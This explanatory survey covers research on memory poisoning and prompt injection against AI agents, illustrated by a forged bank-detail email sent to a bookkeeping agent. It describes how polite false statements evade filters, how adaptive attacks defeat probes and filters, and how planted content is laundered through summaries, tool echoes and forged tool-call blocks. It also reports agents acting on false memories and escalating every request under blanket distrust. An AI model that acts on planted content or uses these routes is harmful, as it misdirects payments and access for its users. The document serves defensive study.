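The main example in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) closely resembles the bank email. An attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent stores the new address and later sends the attacker a message meant for the colleague.

Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios in two versions, one with a commanding tone and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, this time running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of the commanding texts and 6% of the others. DataFilter caught none of the texts in either version. The researchers noticed that the model tended to classify authoritative language as prompt injection, so polite wording was enough to get past it. The gap is very large, though it comes from only 16 scenarios.

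In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) used even plainer content, ordinary false statements such as a wrong count of the user's music playlists. The test system was Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi helps to build and that screens every write in four stages. Aegis caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. These made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut the system's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%.

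The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker knew the questions in advance and could phrase the false statements to match them, and the test wrote the statements to the store without first using a model to select which ones to keep. Neither affects the screening result, because Aegis's filter still checked all 360 texts. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A filter could detect that the playlist count is wrong only if it had the right count, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory.

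A filter that could also read the store might detect that a new statement contradicts an old one. That would help with the playlists, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two bank emails, because an honest change of bank also contradicts the old entry.

Monitoring an agent's actions instead of what it reads can run into the same difficulty. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that used only the sequence of an agent's operations to detect data theft by email. In tests on harmless sessions, the detector raised a flag whenever the agent looked something up in memory and then sent an email. The agent performs the same operations whether it emails a stored deadline to the team or to a thief. Only the recipient's address differs, and the detector didn't check it.

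### Warnings and markers in the prompt

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and try to make the model more careful with it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four such defences. Simple hardening adds a short warning to the system prompt against updating memory based on external content alone. Optimised hardening uses a search program to test many versions of the warning and a language model to improve the wording based on the failures. Marking puts labels around the untrusted document and a reminder after it. The fourth defence combines marking with the simple warning.

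Each defence faced the attack from the main experiments and an adaptive version, which the researchers tuned with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the share of the 500 conversational false memories that each model stored, in per cent, with the original attack first and the adaptive attack second:

| Model | No defence (original attack only) | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Simple hardening and marking |
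|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

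The same simple warning stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4. Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing under the other three defences, whichever attack they faced.

Optimised hardening looked like the best defence against the original attack, but an adapted attack undid most of its protection. On Kimi K2.6, the share of false memories stored rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. The first figure is low partly because the researchers improved the warning through a search that used the original attack and included Kimi K2.5, the model's predecessor, as one of its two models.

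The adaptive attack did worse than the original in some cells, for example against marking on DeepSeek. An adaptive test is one search for a better attack, and it can miss one that exists. For example, Kimi under marking stored about 3% of the false memories in the main test. In a smaller test of adaptive attacks, Pulipaka and colleagues moved the planted text around within the document. Kimi stored 3% when the text came at the end and 61% when it came a quarter of the way through. GPT-5.5 never stored more than 8%.

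In the only test of its effect on ordinary use, hardening did little harm. When users directly asked the models to remember something, the models saved a memory in at least 98.6% of cases. But the optimised warning lets a model save a memory only if the user has typed a request for it, and the bookkeeping agent often works with no user present. Under this rule, the agent would store neither the forged bank details nor the genuine ones, and someone at the company would have to enter the printer's new account by hand.

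### Document scanners and activation probes

Pulipaka and colleagues also had open-weight models scan documents before an assistant read them. The scanner had to detect any planted instructions and mark where they began and ended, so that software could remove only that passage. Gemma-4-26B, the best scanner, caught at least 99.9% of the planted texts and located at least 95% of them. The smallest model caught between 68% and 86%, depending on the documents. No scanner flagged a harmless document.

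These results are much better than PromptArmor's on MPBench, but the task was easier. The planted texts were all explicit and came from 20 fixed templates. The test didn't include the tuned attack, an attacker who knew about the scanners, or plain false facts.

A detector can examine a model's activations as well as text. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it reads. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Developers like probes because they add little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe reuses what the model has already computed, so developers don't need to run a second language model over the text.

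Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on 125 documents, with and without planted instructions. The best single-layer probe reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes can also detect what a text classifier misses. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model scored 0.993 on a difficult test set, compared with 0.709 for a widely available text classifier.

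Probes can detect planted text even when it has no effect on the agent. For GPT-OSS-20B, the best single-layer probe reached 0.98, although none of the 250 attacks in a related test got the model to store a false memory. Detecting planted text can be enough for blocking a document, but an operator can't tell from it whether the agent has been compromised. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore scores detectors separately on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) traces part of their apparent performance to the position, length and formatting of the text.

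Probes are also vulnerable to adaptive attackers. The Qwen probe caught every ordinary injection at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs. Its detection rate fell to 48% when the researchers tuned an attack against it using full access to the model's internals. The same attack lowered the text classifier's detection rate only from 63% to 60%, so the two detectors had different weaknesses. The paper recommends probes as an extra signal and advises against relying on them alone.

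### Filters against adaptive attackers

A fixed benchmark runs each attack once, exactly as written, but real attackers can try again. In the adaptive part of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, one language model analyzes why an attempt failed and another revises the attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get round a model's safety rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with automated search, reinforcement learning or other methods, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Marking untrusted text had held the success rates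 of fixed benchmark attacks to as low as 1%, but the researchers' attacks got past it more than 95% of the time.

Four of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were filters. Attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past the other three, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like normal business messages, and the researchers point out that a filter can't catch these without flagging many more harmless messages. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

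The 90% figure comes from tests in which the attacker had large computing resources and could see each filter's confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster who sends one email to a small company has neither advantage. This limits the figure's use as a forecast, but less than it seems, because Model Armor was the only proprietary filter of the four. An attacker could practise against the other three in private and send only the version that passed.

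An attacker's persistence matters as well as their knowledge. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker wrote to the model directly. The strongest defences that relied on a model's own behaviour collapsed after about 250 rounds, so they would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 100.

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones resist attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks stopped working on the leading models in mid-2025. Human attackers have nearly stopped succeeding too. Attacks reused from a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

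The same Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for an injection that works. They tested it in 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. Because the model has no reason to refuse a harmless action as dangerous, these scenarios test whether it obeys the wrong party. The attack worked reliably on models that had seemed robust, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable. Open-weight models, including Kimi K3, did especially badly. The team had switched off Gemini's external protections, so the results measure the models' own resistance and don't show how well current filters would stop the same attacker.

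### Whether screening could be enough

All of the experiments so far leave room for a better filter. The argument that no filter of this kind can suffice doesn't depend on any particular product. For the bank emails, it goes like this:

1. A filter that reads only the text will treat two identical texts in the same way.
2. An attacker can write a forged email that matches an honest one in everything except the account number, and the number doesn't show who owns the account.
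3. The filter will therefore flag such forgeries exactly as often as it flags their honest counterparts: P(flagged | forged) = P(flagged | honest).
4. The company has to accept honest changes of bank, and a single accepted forgery can be very expensive.

A filter that wrongly stops 1% of honest bank changes will stop only 1% of well-made forgeries, so the company needs some check besides the text. This conclusion depends on what attackers really do and how many wrongly stopped changes the company can tolerate.

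Screening can still help if many real attacks are crude. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they recommend filters as one part of a defence. The planted-memory links that Microsoft found in email traffic were crude, since they openly told assistants what to remember. But Microsoft was looking for links of that kind, and its search would have missed a plain false statement in an email. Nobody has good figures on how many real attempts are crude. Even if nearly all are, an attacker can earn enough from one successful payment fraud to make a more careful attempt worthwhile.

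A model's internal signals can reveal disguised instructions that screening the text would miss, as the Qwen probe showed. The first premise still applies to the bank emails, though, because a model computes its activations from the text it has been given. If the model didn't learn who owns the account in training and its context window doesn't include it, a probe can't find that information.

Screening is worth keeping because a probe or a small classifier uses very little compute per message, and removing the obvious attacks leaves fewer for slower checks. Most of the effort goes into handling false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns, and that the defences which survive adaptive attacks tend to use something the attacker can't easily change, such as where the content came from.

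Torres and colleagues tried a check like this, in which a language model judged each new memory on who had sent it and what harm it could do, as well as on its wording. With three of the four models they used, the strictest version let in an average of 15% of the descriptive attacks, compared with nearly all without a check. With the fourth, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it let in 77%. The researchers didn't test the check against attackers who knew about it.

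A filter that can't tell which of two emails is forged can still recognise that both are about a change of bank account and hold them until someone has phoned the supplier. A small company gets few such messages, so it could check every one.

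## How stored content loses its origin

A rule that holds every change of bank details until someone has phoned the supplier works while the request is still in an email. Once the agent has stored the account number and the system has shortened, merged and summarised the entry, the text may no longer show that the number came from outside the company or that anyone was unsure of it.

### One sentence through three rewrites

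Suppose the printer's March email is genuine, but the printer isn't certain about the new bank. The table shows how three ordinary rewrites change one sentence from that email.

| Stage | Text | What this step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Email, 3 March | "We expect to move to account 20417786 this month, but the bank hasn't confirmed it yet." | – |
| Agent's note | "3 March: printer says it is moving to account 20417786 (message 214)." | The hedge |
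| Merged supplier entry | "Printer: monthly invoices, 30 days to pay, account 20417786 (message 214 and two others)." | The speaker and the date |
| Later summary | "We pay the printer monthly into account 20417786." | The link to the source |

The account number is the same in every row, and each rewrite is reasonable by itself. But the plan in the email has become an established practice in the summary. If the bank turns the printer down, the agent will send the April payment to an account the printer never got. An accountant who then opens the store will find a sentence that looks like the company's own record.

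*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names this effect provenance laundering, in which consolidation removes an entry's source but preserves or increases the entry's apparent authority. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from provenance loss, in which only the information about an entry's origin disappears. Laundering also requires the entry to appear to have a stronger role than its origin justifies. An agent that refused to act on entries without a source would still suffer from provenance loss, but the loss wouldn't give those entries extra authority.

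Laundering can happen to a true statement, unlike memory poisoning. It also differs from the propagation measured in MemoryDojo, because a propagated copy can still name its source. Laundering does not require an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in runs without an attack.

Switching off long-term memory doesn't remove the problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session needs summarising, so any long-running agent is exposed. Developers can add a check where a memory manager selects what to store, but a summariser has to process the whole context window and loses the sources as it condenses the text.

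A test that checks only for immediate harm can miss laundering. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports an attack success rate of 8.3% and a laundering rate of 99% in one experiment with a small Qwen model. The attack mostly failed at the time, but it left external content in the store in a more authoritative form. Filtering by source after summarisation also failed, because the summary no longer contained the sources. Some defences therefore tie an entry's authority to its origin when the entry is written.

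### Whether agents notice a hedge

Losing a hedge matters only if the agent would have paid attention to it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that decides who may open which files. Clearance has four levels, from viewer through editor and admin to owner, and the agent can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. A user called Alice is really a viewer, but the agent's memory contains a claim that she is an admin. Kwon kept the false claim the same and varied only its wording. The table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly granted, in per cent:

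| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, with a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
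| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents granted every request that an admin is allowed to make and refused only those that require an owner. The 81% figure is therefore the highest possible with the false claim, and it depends on the mix of requests.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the phrasing and ignore the source. The evidence for this is stronger for weak sources than for strong ones. Attributing the claim to a user substantially reduced trust in only one model. But the flat statement already produced maximum trust, so the test couldn't show whether an official source adds any. A second test, in which an agent approved expenses from an inflated budget figure, had the same ceiling. Hedges also worked less well in that test. Sonnet wrongly approved 33% of requests when the memory said the figure was "probably" right, compared with 38% when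 it stated the figure flatly.

Some hedges barely affect whether a model grants a request. When the memory listed Alice as "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models granted as many requests as when it listed her as an admin without the hedge. Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in its written reasoning for 18 of the 19 requests it granted under the hedged wording, while GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it. Most of these models are old or small, though, and GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay.

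### How memory products rewrite remarks

Kwon then gave remarks about Alice to two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. One remark mentioned her promotion in passing, next to a complaint about a broken coffee machine. Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". It had converted "last Friday" to a calendar date, which made the stored version look more official than the remark.

Both products stored all five test remarks as flat facts. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none contains a word like "probably", so these results mainly show that the products drop the speaker and the casual setting. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used explicit hedges, with 12 subjects for each kind. Zep stored none of the remarks containing "probably" as flat facts. It stored 11 of the 12 rumours as flat facts and removed the speaker from all 12 attributed claims, although it kept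 the original text alongside.

Outdated entries led to the same result even when nobody had said anything false. In Kwon's test conversations, Alice had been an admin and later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the entry and Sonnet wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the store still listed her promotion as an unqualified fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each figure comes from only 16 requests. The printer's unconfirmed account could cause the same error if the printer announced the failed move by phone.

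When a comparison store saved each remark verbatim, every model except Sonnet still granted as much as it did with Mem0. Telling the model that extracts facts to keep any doubt in the sentence it stores worked better. On hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left confident statements usable. It would not help against the forged bank email, because the email's author can sound certain.

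### Passive tags and active distrust

A developer might instead leave the entry unchanged and attach a warning. Kwon compared a passive tag, which marks the value as unchecked, with an active distrust instruction, which labels the value unreliable and requires the agent to escalate any decision that depends on it.

With the passive tag, wrong grants fell from 77% to 18% for Sonnet and to 33% for Haiku. They fell only to 71% for Llama and not at all for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. This seems to conflict with the earlier table, where "recorded but never verified" stopped nearly everything. Kwon attributes this to a model being able to ignore a tag next to a confident sentence more easily than doubt within the sentence. The wordings also differed, so the comparison is imperfect.

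The active distrust instruction eliminated wrong grants on all five models, but it did this by stopping the agents from deciding. When Kwon attached it to correct memories, every model escalated every request. The passive tag also caused needless escalations with correct memories, at rates ranging from 0% for Qwen to 74% for Haiku.

The agents made good decisions once they could check the memory against another source. Kwon gave three of the models access to a staff directory with Alice's true clearance, and they correctly granted or refused requests without escalating any. Even without a warning, the agents followed the directory when it conflicted with the memory. The directory was always correct in this test, but a second source in a real company may not be.

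### What happens to authority when a system writes memory

Kwon's agents had no rule about who was entitled to make a claim. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this question using 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, such as the user's home city. The user states it in one conversation, while in the other it appears only in a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never accepts it. A later task requires a tool call that uses the claim, and the agent may make that call only if the claim came from the user.

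The researchers had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. When the claim hadn't come from the user, there were three possible outcomes. The model could omit the claim, store it with its authority preserved ("a third-party report says..."), or upgrade its authority by storing it as a plain fact, preference, decision or rule. On average, it omitted 74.0% of these claims, preserved the authority of 8.2% and upgraded 17.8%. The rates for each set of instructions are as follows, in per cent:

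| Instructions | Omitted | Authority preserved | Authority upgraded | Upgraded, as a share of claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, classic | 92.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 95 |
| LangMem | 66.1 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 47 |
| Researchers' own, modelled on Mem0 | 82.9 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 96 |
| Mem0, additive | 65.8 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 50 |
| Minimal instructions | 74.7 | 3.7 | 21.6 | 85 |
| Letta | 69.8 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 73 |
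| Graphiti | 66.8 | 9.3 | 24.0 | 72 |

Mem0's classic instructions have the lowest upgrade rate because models using them stored very few of these claims, but 95% of the claims they did store lost their limits. LangMem's instructions call for qualifying reported or uncertain information, and Mem0's additive instructions call for attributing what is stored. With each of these two sets, about half of the stored claims kept their limits. These figures come from testing the instructions on a shared system, so the finished products may behave differently.

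The choice of model mattered more for the overall upgrade rate, which ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference again came from models leaving claims out. GPT-5.5 stored only 11% of the claims and upgraded nearly half of those.

A bookkeeping agent can't rely on leaving claims out, because its job includes storing account numbers. In the test closest to this situation, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something the model had to store, and the upgrade rate rose from 21.6% with the minimal instructions to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who had said what lowered the rate to 9.9%, with almost no loss of stored claims. With that instruction, the rate was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

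### Labels in the prompt

Zhan and colleagues next gave memories directly to the seven models and checked whether they made the later tool call. The labels used in this test say whether a claim came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The prompt also explains what each label permits. The table gives averages, in per cent:

| Memory shown to the model | Calls made without authority | Calls made with authority |
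|---|---|---|
| Source removed | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Source stated in the sentence | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Source removed, general warning added | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Source removed, correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Source stated, correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |
| Source removed, least trusted label on every memory | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Without the source, the models acted on forbidden and permitted claims equally often, as expected when the two memories are identical. The general warning made them act less often on both. Only correct labels stopped most of the forbidden calls without affecting the permitted ones. Only the exact tool call counted as a success, which helps explain why the success rate stayed near 54%.

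The last row tests a rule that gives each memory the least trusted label of any source in the conversation. If a system merges a user's statement with a line from an email, the rule keeps the merged entry from having more authority than the email. But every conversation contained a tool result, so every memory got the lowest label, including the user's own statements, and task success fell to 5.1%. Almost all of those successes came from GPT-5.4 mini, which did not follow the label about a third of the time. In a test of the full process with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent completed none of the 350 permitted tasks.

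The bookkeeping company would have the same problem if one email lowered the authority of every entry the agent wrote that week. To avoid this, the system has to record which message each entry came from. Zhan and colleagues had a model record this while the original conversation was still available. Forbidden calls in the full process fell from 59 in 350 to none, and completed tasks rose from 139 to 140. The 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, so the true rate of forbidden calls could still be as high as 7%.

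These labels worked much better than Kwon's passive tag. The models were mostly newer, and the prompt specified what each label allowed. Kwon's distrust instruction also told agents what to do, and they followed it, but neither that instruction nor the least trusted label distinguished correct memories from false ones. Even with correct labels, the bookkeeping agent would need the user's approval to use the printer's real account number under this policy, because it receives all its email as tool results.

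### Logs, citations and re-runs

Suppose the agent has paid a fraudster and the company wants to know why. The failure may look like a mistake by the model, a confusion that *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examines. An investigator has three kinds of evidence, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by how they are obtained.

A log can show that the entry with the new account number was in the context window when the model produced the payment call, but it can't show that the payment would have been different without it. Forty other entries may have been there too. Recording more detail doesn't help, because the log would still cover only the run that happened and not a run without that entry.

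A citation is the model's own account of what it relied on. Wang and colleagues consider this the weakest evidence, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on an entry it never mentions. They also distinguish influence from support, because a false entry can cause a payment without justifying it.

A re-run tests the cause directly by removing an entry and repeating the task. One version keeps the original action fixed and measures how much less likely the model finds it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the score of an entry as

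score = average log-probability of the action's tokens with the entry − the same average without it

A high score means the action depended heavily on the entry. The other version has the agent act again and compares what it does, which requires restoring the conditions of the original run. *DriftGuard* (2026) starts both runs from the same saved state of the agent, its tools and its environment, with the same random seed. It repeats each pair three times and takes a majority vote.

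Deleting a whole entry to test whether it caused an action can be misleading. Without any account number, the agent can't pay the printer, so even a legitimate entry would appear to have caused the payment. *DriftGuard* instead removes the suspect part and keeps the harmless content. An investigator could restore the printer's old account number and see where the money goes.

*The Misattribution Gap* describes a search that first repeats the task three times to confirm that the harm recurs reliably. It then removes entries one at a time, starting with those the system retrieves most often, until the harm stops. The search ends without a result if the harm doesn't recur reliably or if no single removal prevents it.

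### Two copies of a false entry

By the time the May invoice arrives, the store of the deceived company holds two entries with the fraudster's account number. Entry A is the note from the March email, and entry B is the agent's record of the April payment. Suppose either one is enough to send the May payment to the fraudster. Write the harm as 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- A and B present: 1
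- only A present: 1
- only B present: 1
- neither present: 0

Removing only A leaves the harm at 1, and so does removing only B. A search that removes one entry at a time will therefore miss both, although together they caused all the harm. *MeClear* (2026) proves that the same is true of any number of interchangeable copies.

The investigator can instead vary which other entries are present, as *MemCredit* (2026) does. With B already gone, removing A changes the harm from 1 to 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the harm each entry adds over all the orders in which the entries could be added. Whichever of A and B comes first adds the entire harm, and the other adds nothing. Each entry therefore gets a share of ½, and each of *r* copies would get 1/*r*.

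The proof assumes that one copy does as much damage as several. If agreeing entries strengthen one another, as Yang and colleagues suspect, removing one may reduce the harm slightly, and the simple search could detect that reduction. The number of combinations is a more practical difficulty. Twenty entries have over a million, so an exact calculation is impractical for most stores and investigators have to sample. An account number is easier to handle because a text search can find every entry that contains it, and the investigator can remove them all together. Paraphrases of a false rule are much harder to group.

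Equal shares also don't show that the agent wrote B only because it had acted on A in April. To trace both entries to the March email, the investigator needs either a record of what each entry was derived from or a saved state from before the email arrived, from which to rerun the later sessions.

### What current systems record

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing in agents and rated what memory systems record. All seven memory systems they compared at least partly supported recording writes and retrievals. None fully supported handling conflicts between entries, detecting stale entries or checking an entry against evidence. The only tools rated as fully supporting conflict handling and evidence checks track information during a run from outside the memory system, and the information they collect doesn't last beyond the session. This is a serious gap when an email that arrives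 in March can affect a payment in April.

The researchers chose the works by following citations from 15 starting papers, and they had no independent second rater, so they may have missed systems or judged some too harshly. They advise anyone building an agent that auditors can examine to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable rather than on finer logs.

They also found no agent-tracing system described as protecting its log from later changes. Without such protection, whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This hardly matters to a developer looking for a bug in their own system. But if the bookkeeping company asked its insurer to cover the lost payment, the insurer would have to trust a log that the company could have altered.

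## Verifying stored entries: integrity, origin and authority

A company can detect changes to its log and to the entries in its agent's context store by keeping a hash of each. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different hash. But anyone who can edit both the text and the stored hash can compute a new hash to match the edited text. A digital signature is harder to replace because producing it takes a secret key. It shows whose key signed the text and whether the text has changed since. The insurer would still want someone other than the company to hold the key, or at least a dated copy of the hashes.

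Neither tool would have stopped the April payment, because nobody changed the entry after the agent wrote it.

### Five questions about an entry

The entry with the fraudster's account number raises five separate questions:

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the forged bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Is it unaltered? | A hash or signature | Yes |
| Who supplied it? | A signature, or a record of the channel it came through | The agent wrote it, from an email by an unverified sender |
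| Is it true? | A source independent of the email | No |
| Is it current? | A date and a search for later changes | It is the newest notice in the store |
| What may it cause? | A rule that the company sets | A payment, unless a rule forbids it |

The first question is about integrity, the second about origin and the last about authority. An entry is valid if it is both true and current. For example, the company's owner typed in the printer's old account number, which was correct for years until the printer closed the account. The entry is now wrong, but its signature still verifies.

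A signature also establishes origin only as far back as the signer. If the agent signs its own notes, the signature shows that the agent wrote the note but doesn't verify the email it was based on. A signature on the email would expose some forgeries, but not an email that a fraudster sends from the printer's own mailbox after taking it over.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks. The signatures stopped an attacker who wrote to the store with an unregistered key. They failed against planted records of past work and against a planted document that the agent had summarised, because a legitimate key had signed the entry in both cases. In a related test, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the agent treated the summary as trusted and sent the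 attacker's email.

### Stored history that runs a tool

Integrity matters most where stored data can trigger actions without a model reading it. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes such a case. An agent's message history holds text, tool calls and tool results, each in its own block, and an application can save this history and load it later.

In the Python version of the toolkit, if the last message in the history contains a tool-call block, the agent runs that tool as soon as the agent is invoked, without calling the model first. Whoever wrote the block has chosen the tool and its arguments. If an outsider could add a payment call to the end of the bookkeeping agent's saved history, the model would have no chance to refuse it, and a warning in the system prompt would have no effect. Only a check between the agent and the payment tool could stop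 the call.

The documentation advises developers to build the history from their own application and keep it in storage that only the application can write to. Developers who have to accept history from elsewhere should strip tool-call blocks from the end until none remain there, because removing one message can expose another such block. This prevents the history from triggering a tool directly, but an earlier forged tool result can still mislead the model.

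If the application signs each saved history and checks the signature on loading, it will detect a payment call added after saving. The check will still pass if the application itself saved a history containing the forged bank email as a normal tool result. The signature then confirms that the history is an unaltered record of what happened, but it doesn't make the account number in it any more reliable.

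### Binding authority to origin

In the toolkit, a block's type and position decide what it can cause. Most memory defences look at an entry's wording or its recorded ancestry instead. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that neither is a sound basis for authority. The argument runs as follows:

1. To decide whether an entry may support a consequential action, a defence needs some signal about the entry.
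2. Filters and trust scores take that signal from the entry's content. Lineage defences take it from a record of which earlier entries this one came from.
3. An attacker can improve both signals without the consent of anyone the company trusts, for instance because the agent paraphrases the planted text, and the text keeps its effect on later behaviour.
4. A defence that relies on these signals will therefore accept some entries that it should refuse.
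5. The channel through which content first arrived is a fact that no later rewriting can change, if the system records it at the time of writing.
6. Authority should therefore depend on the recorded origin, and everything derived from an entry should inherit it.

Louck calls a defence malleable if it has the weakness in the third premise. Suppose a defence *D* gives each entry a label, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. It is malleable if there is an entry *x* and a rewriting *t* available to the attacker such that

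D(t(x)) > D(x)

There are three ways to launder an entry in this sense. In self-summarisation, the agent restates the planted content in its own words, as it does when it turns the bank email into a note. In a trusted-tool echo, a tool the company relies on returns the attacker's content, for example after someone copies the new account number into the supplier database that the tool searches. In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several items that agree, such as an email, an invoice and a payment reminder with the same account number.

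Louck's own design is an application of information-flow control, the practice of tracking how data of different trust levels combine. A monitor outside the model labels each entry by its channel. Values that come from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, and the agent's own notes can inform an answer. Untrusted external content can appear in an answer, marked with its source, but can't support an action. A derived entry takes the lowest level among its sources:

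authority(entry) = min{authority(s) : s is a source of the entry}

The monitor can't inspect the inner workings of most tools, so it applies the rule to the inputs the agent gives them. It treats a tool's result as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all of its inputs were trusted. The agent's record of the April payment would therefore inherit the untrusted label of the March email, and the two entries together would have no more authority than the email alone.

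There has to be a way to raise the label, or the company could never pay the printer after it changed banks. Louck allows an action based on an untrusted value if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, such as the company's own register and the bank. Copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. Otherwise, the user can authorise the action with a single-use token tied to the tool, the value and the amount. A small company will rarely have two independent sources for a supplier's account number, so someone would usually have to approve the payment. Louck does not say how often two sources exist for routine actions.

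### Test results and the proof

Louck tested the design on eight models with scenarios from areas such as payroll, procurement and healthcare. The table shows averages over the models, in per cent:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources confirmed them | Legitimate actions run without confirmation from anyone |
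|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content trust score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control that trusts stored memory | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow almost directly from the rule. If every label is correct, the monitor refuses any value that comes only from an untrusted source, so a successful attack would have meant a programming error. The results in the other rows depend on Louck's own versions of the competing defences. The fourth treats all retrieved memory as trusted, so it was bound to fail, and a version that kept its labels in memory might have done much better.

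Louck ran two further tests on three models to check whether the competing defences had been badly tuned. In the first, a language model scored each memory for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an action. When every legitimate action was allowed, 26% of laundered attacks got through. Reducing this to below 5% without blocking every action meant blocking two-thirds of the legitimate ones. In the second, a stricter lineage defence refused any entry whose ancestry was unclear. This cut the success rate of self-summarisation attacks from 78% to zero, but 74% of tool-echo attacks still succeeded, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear.

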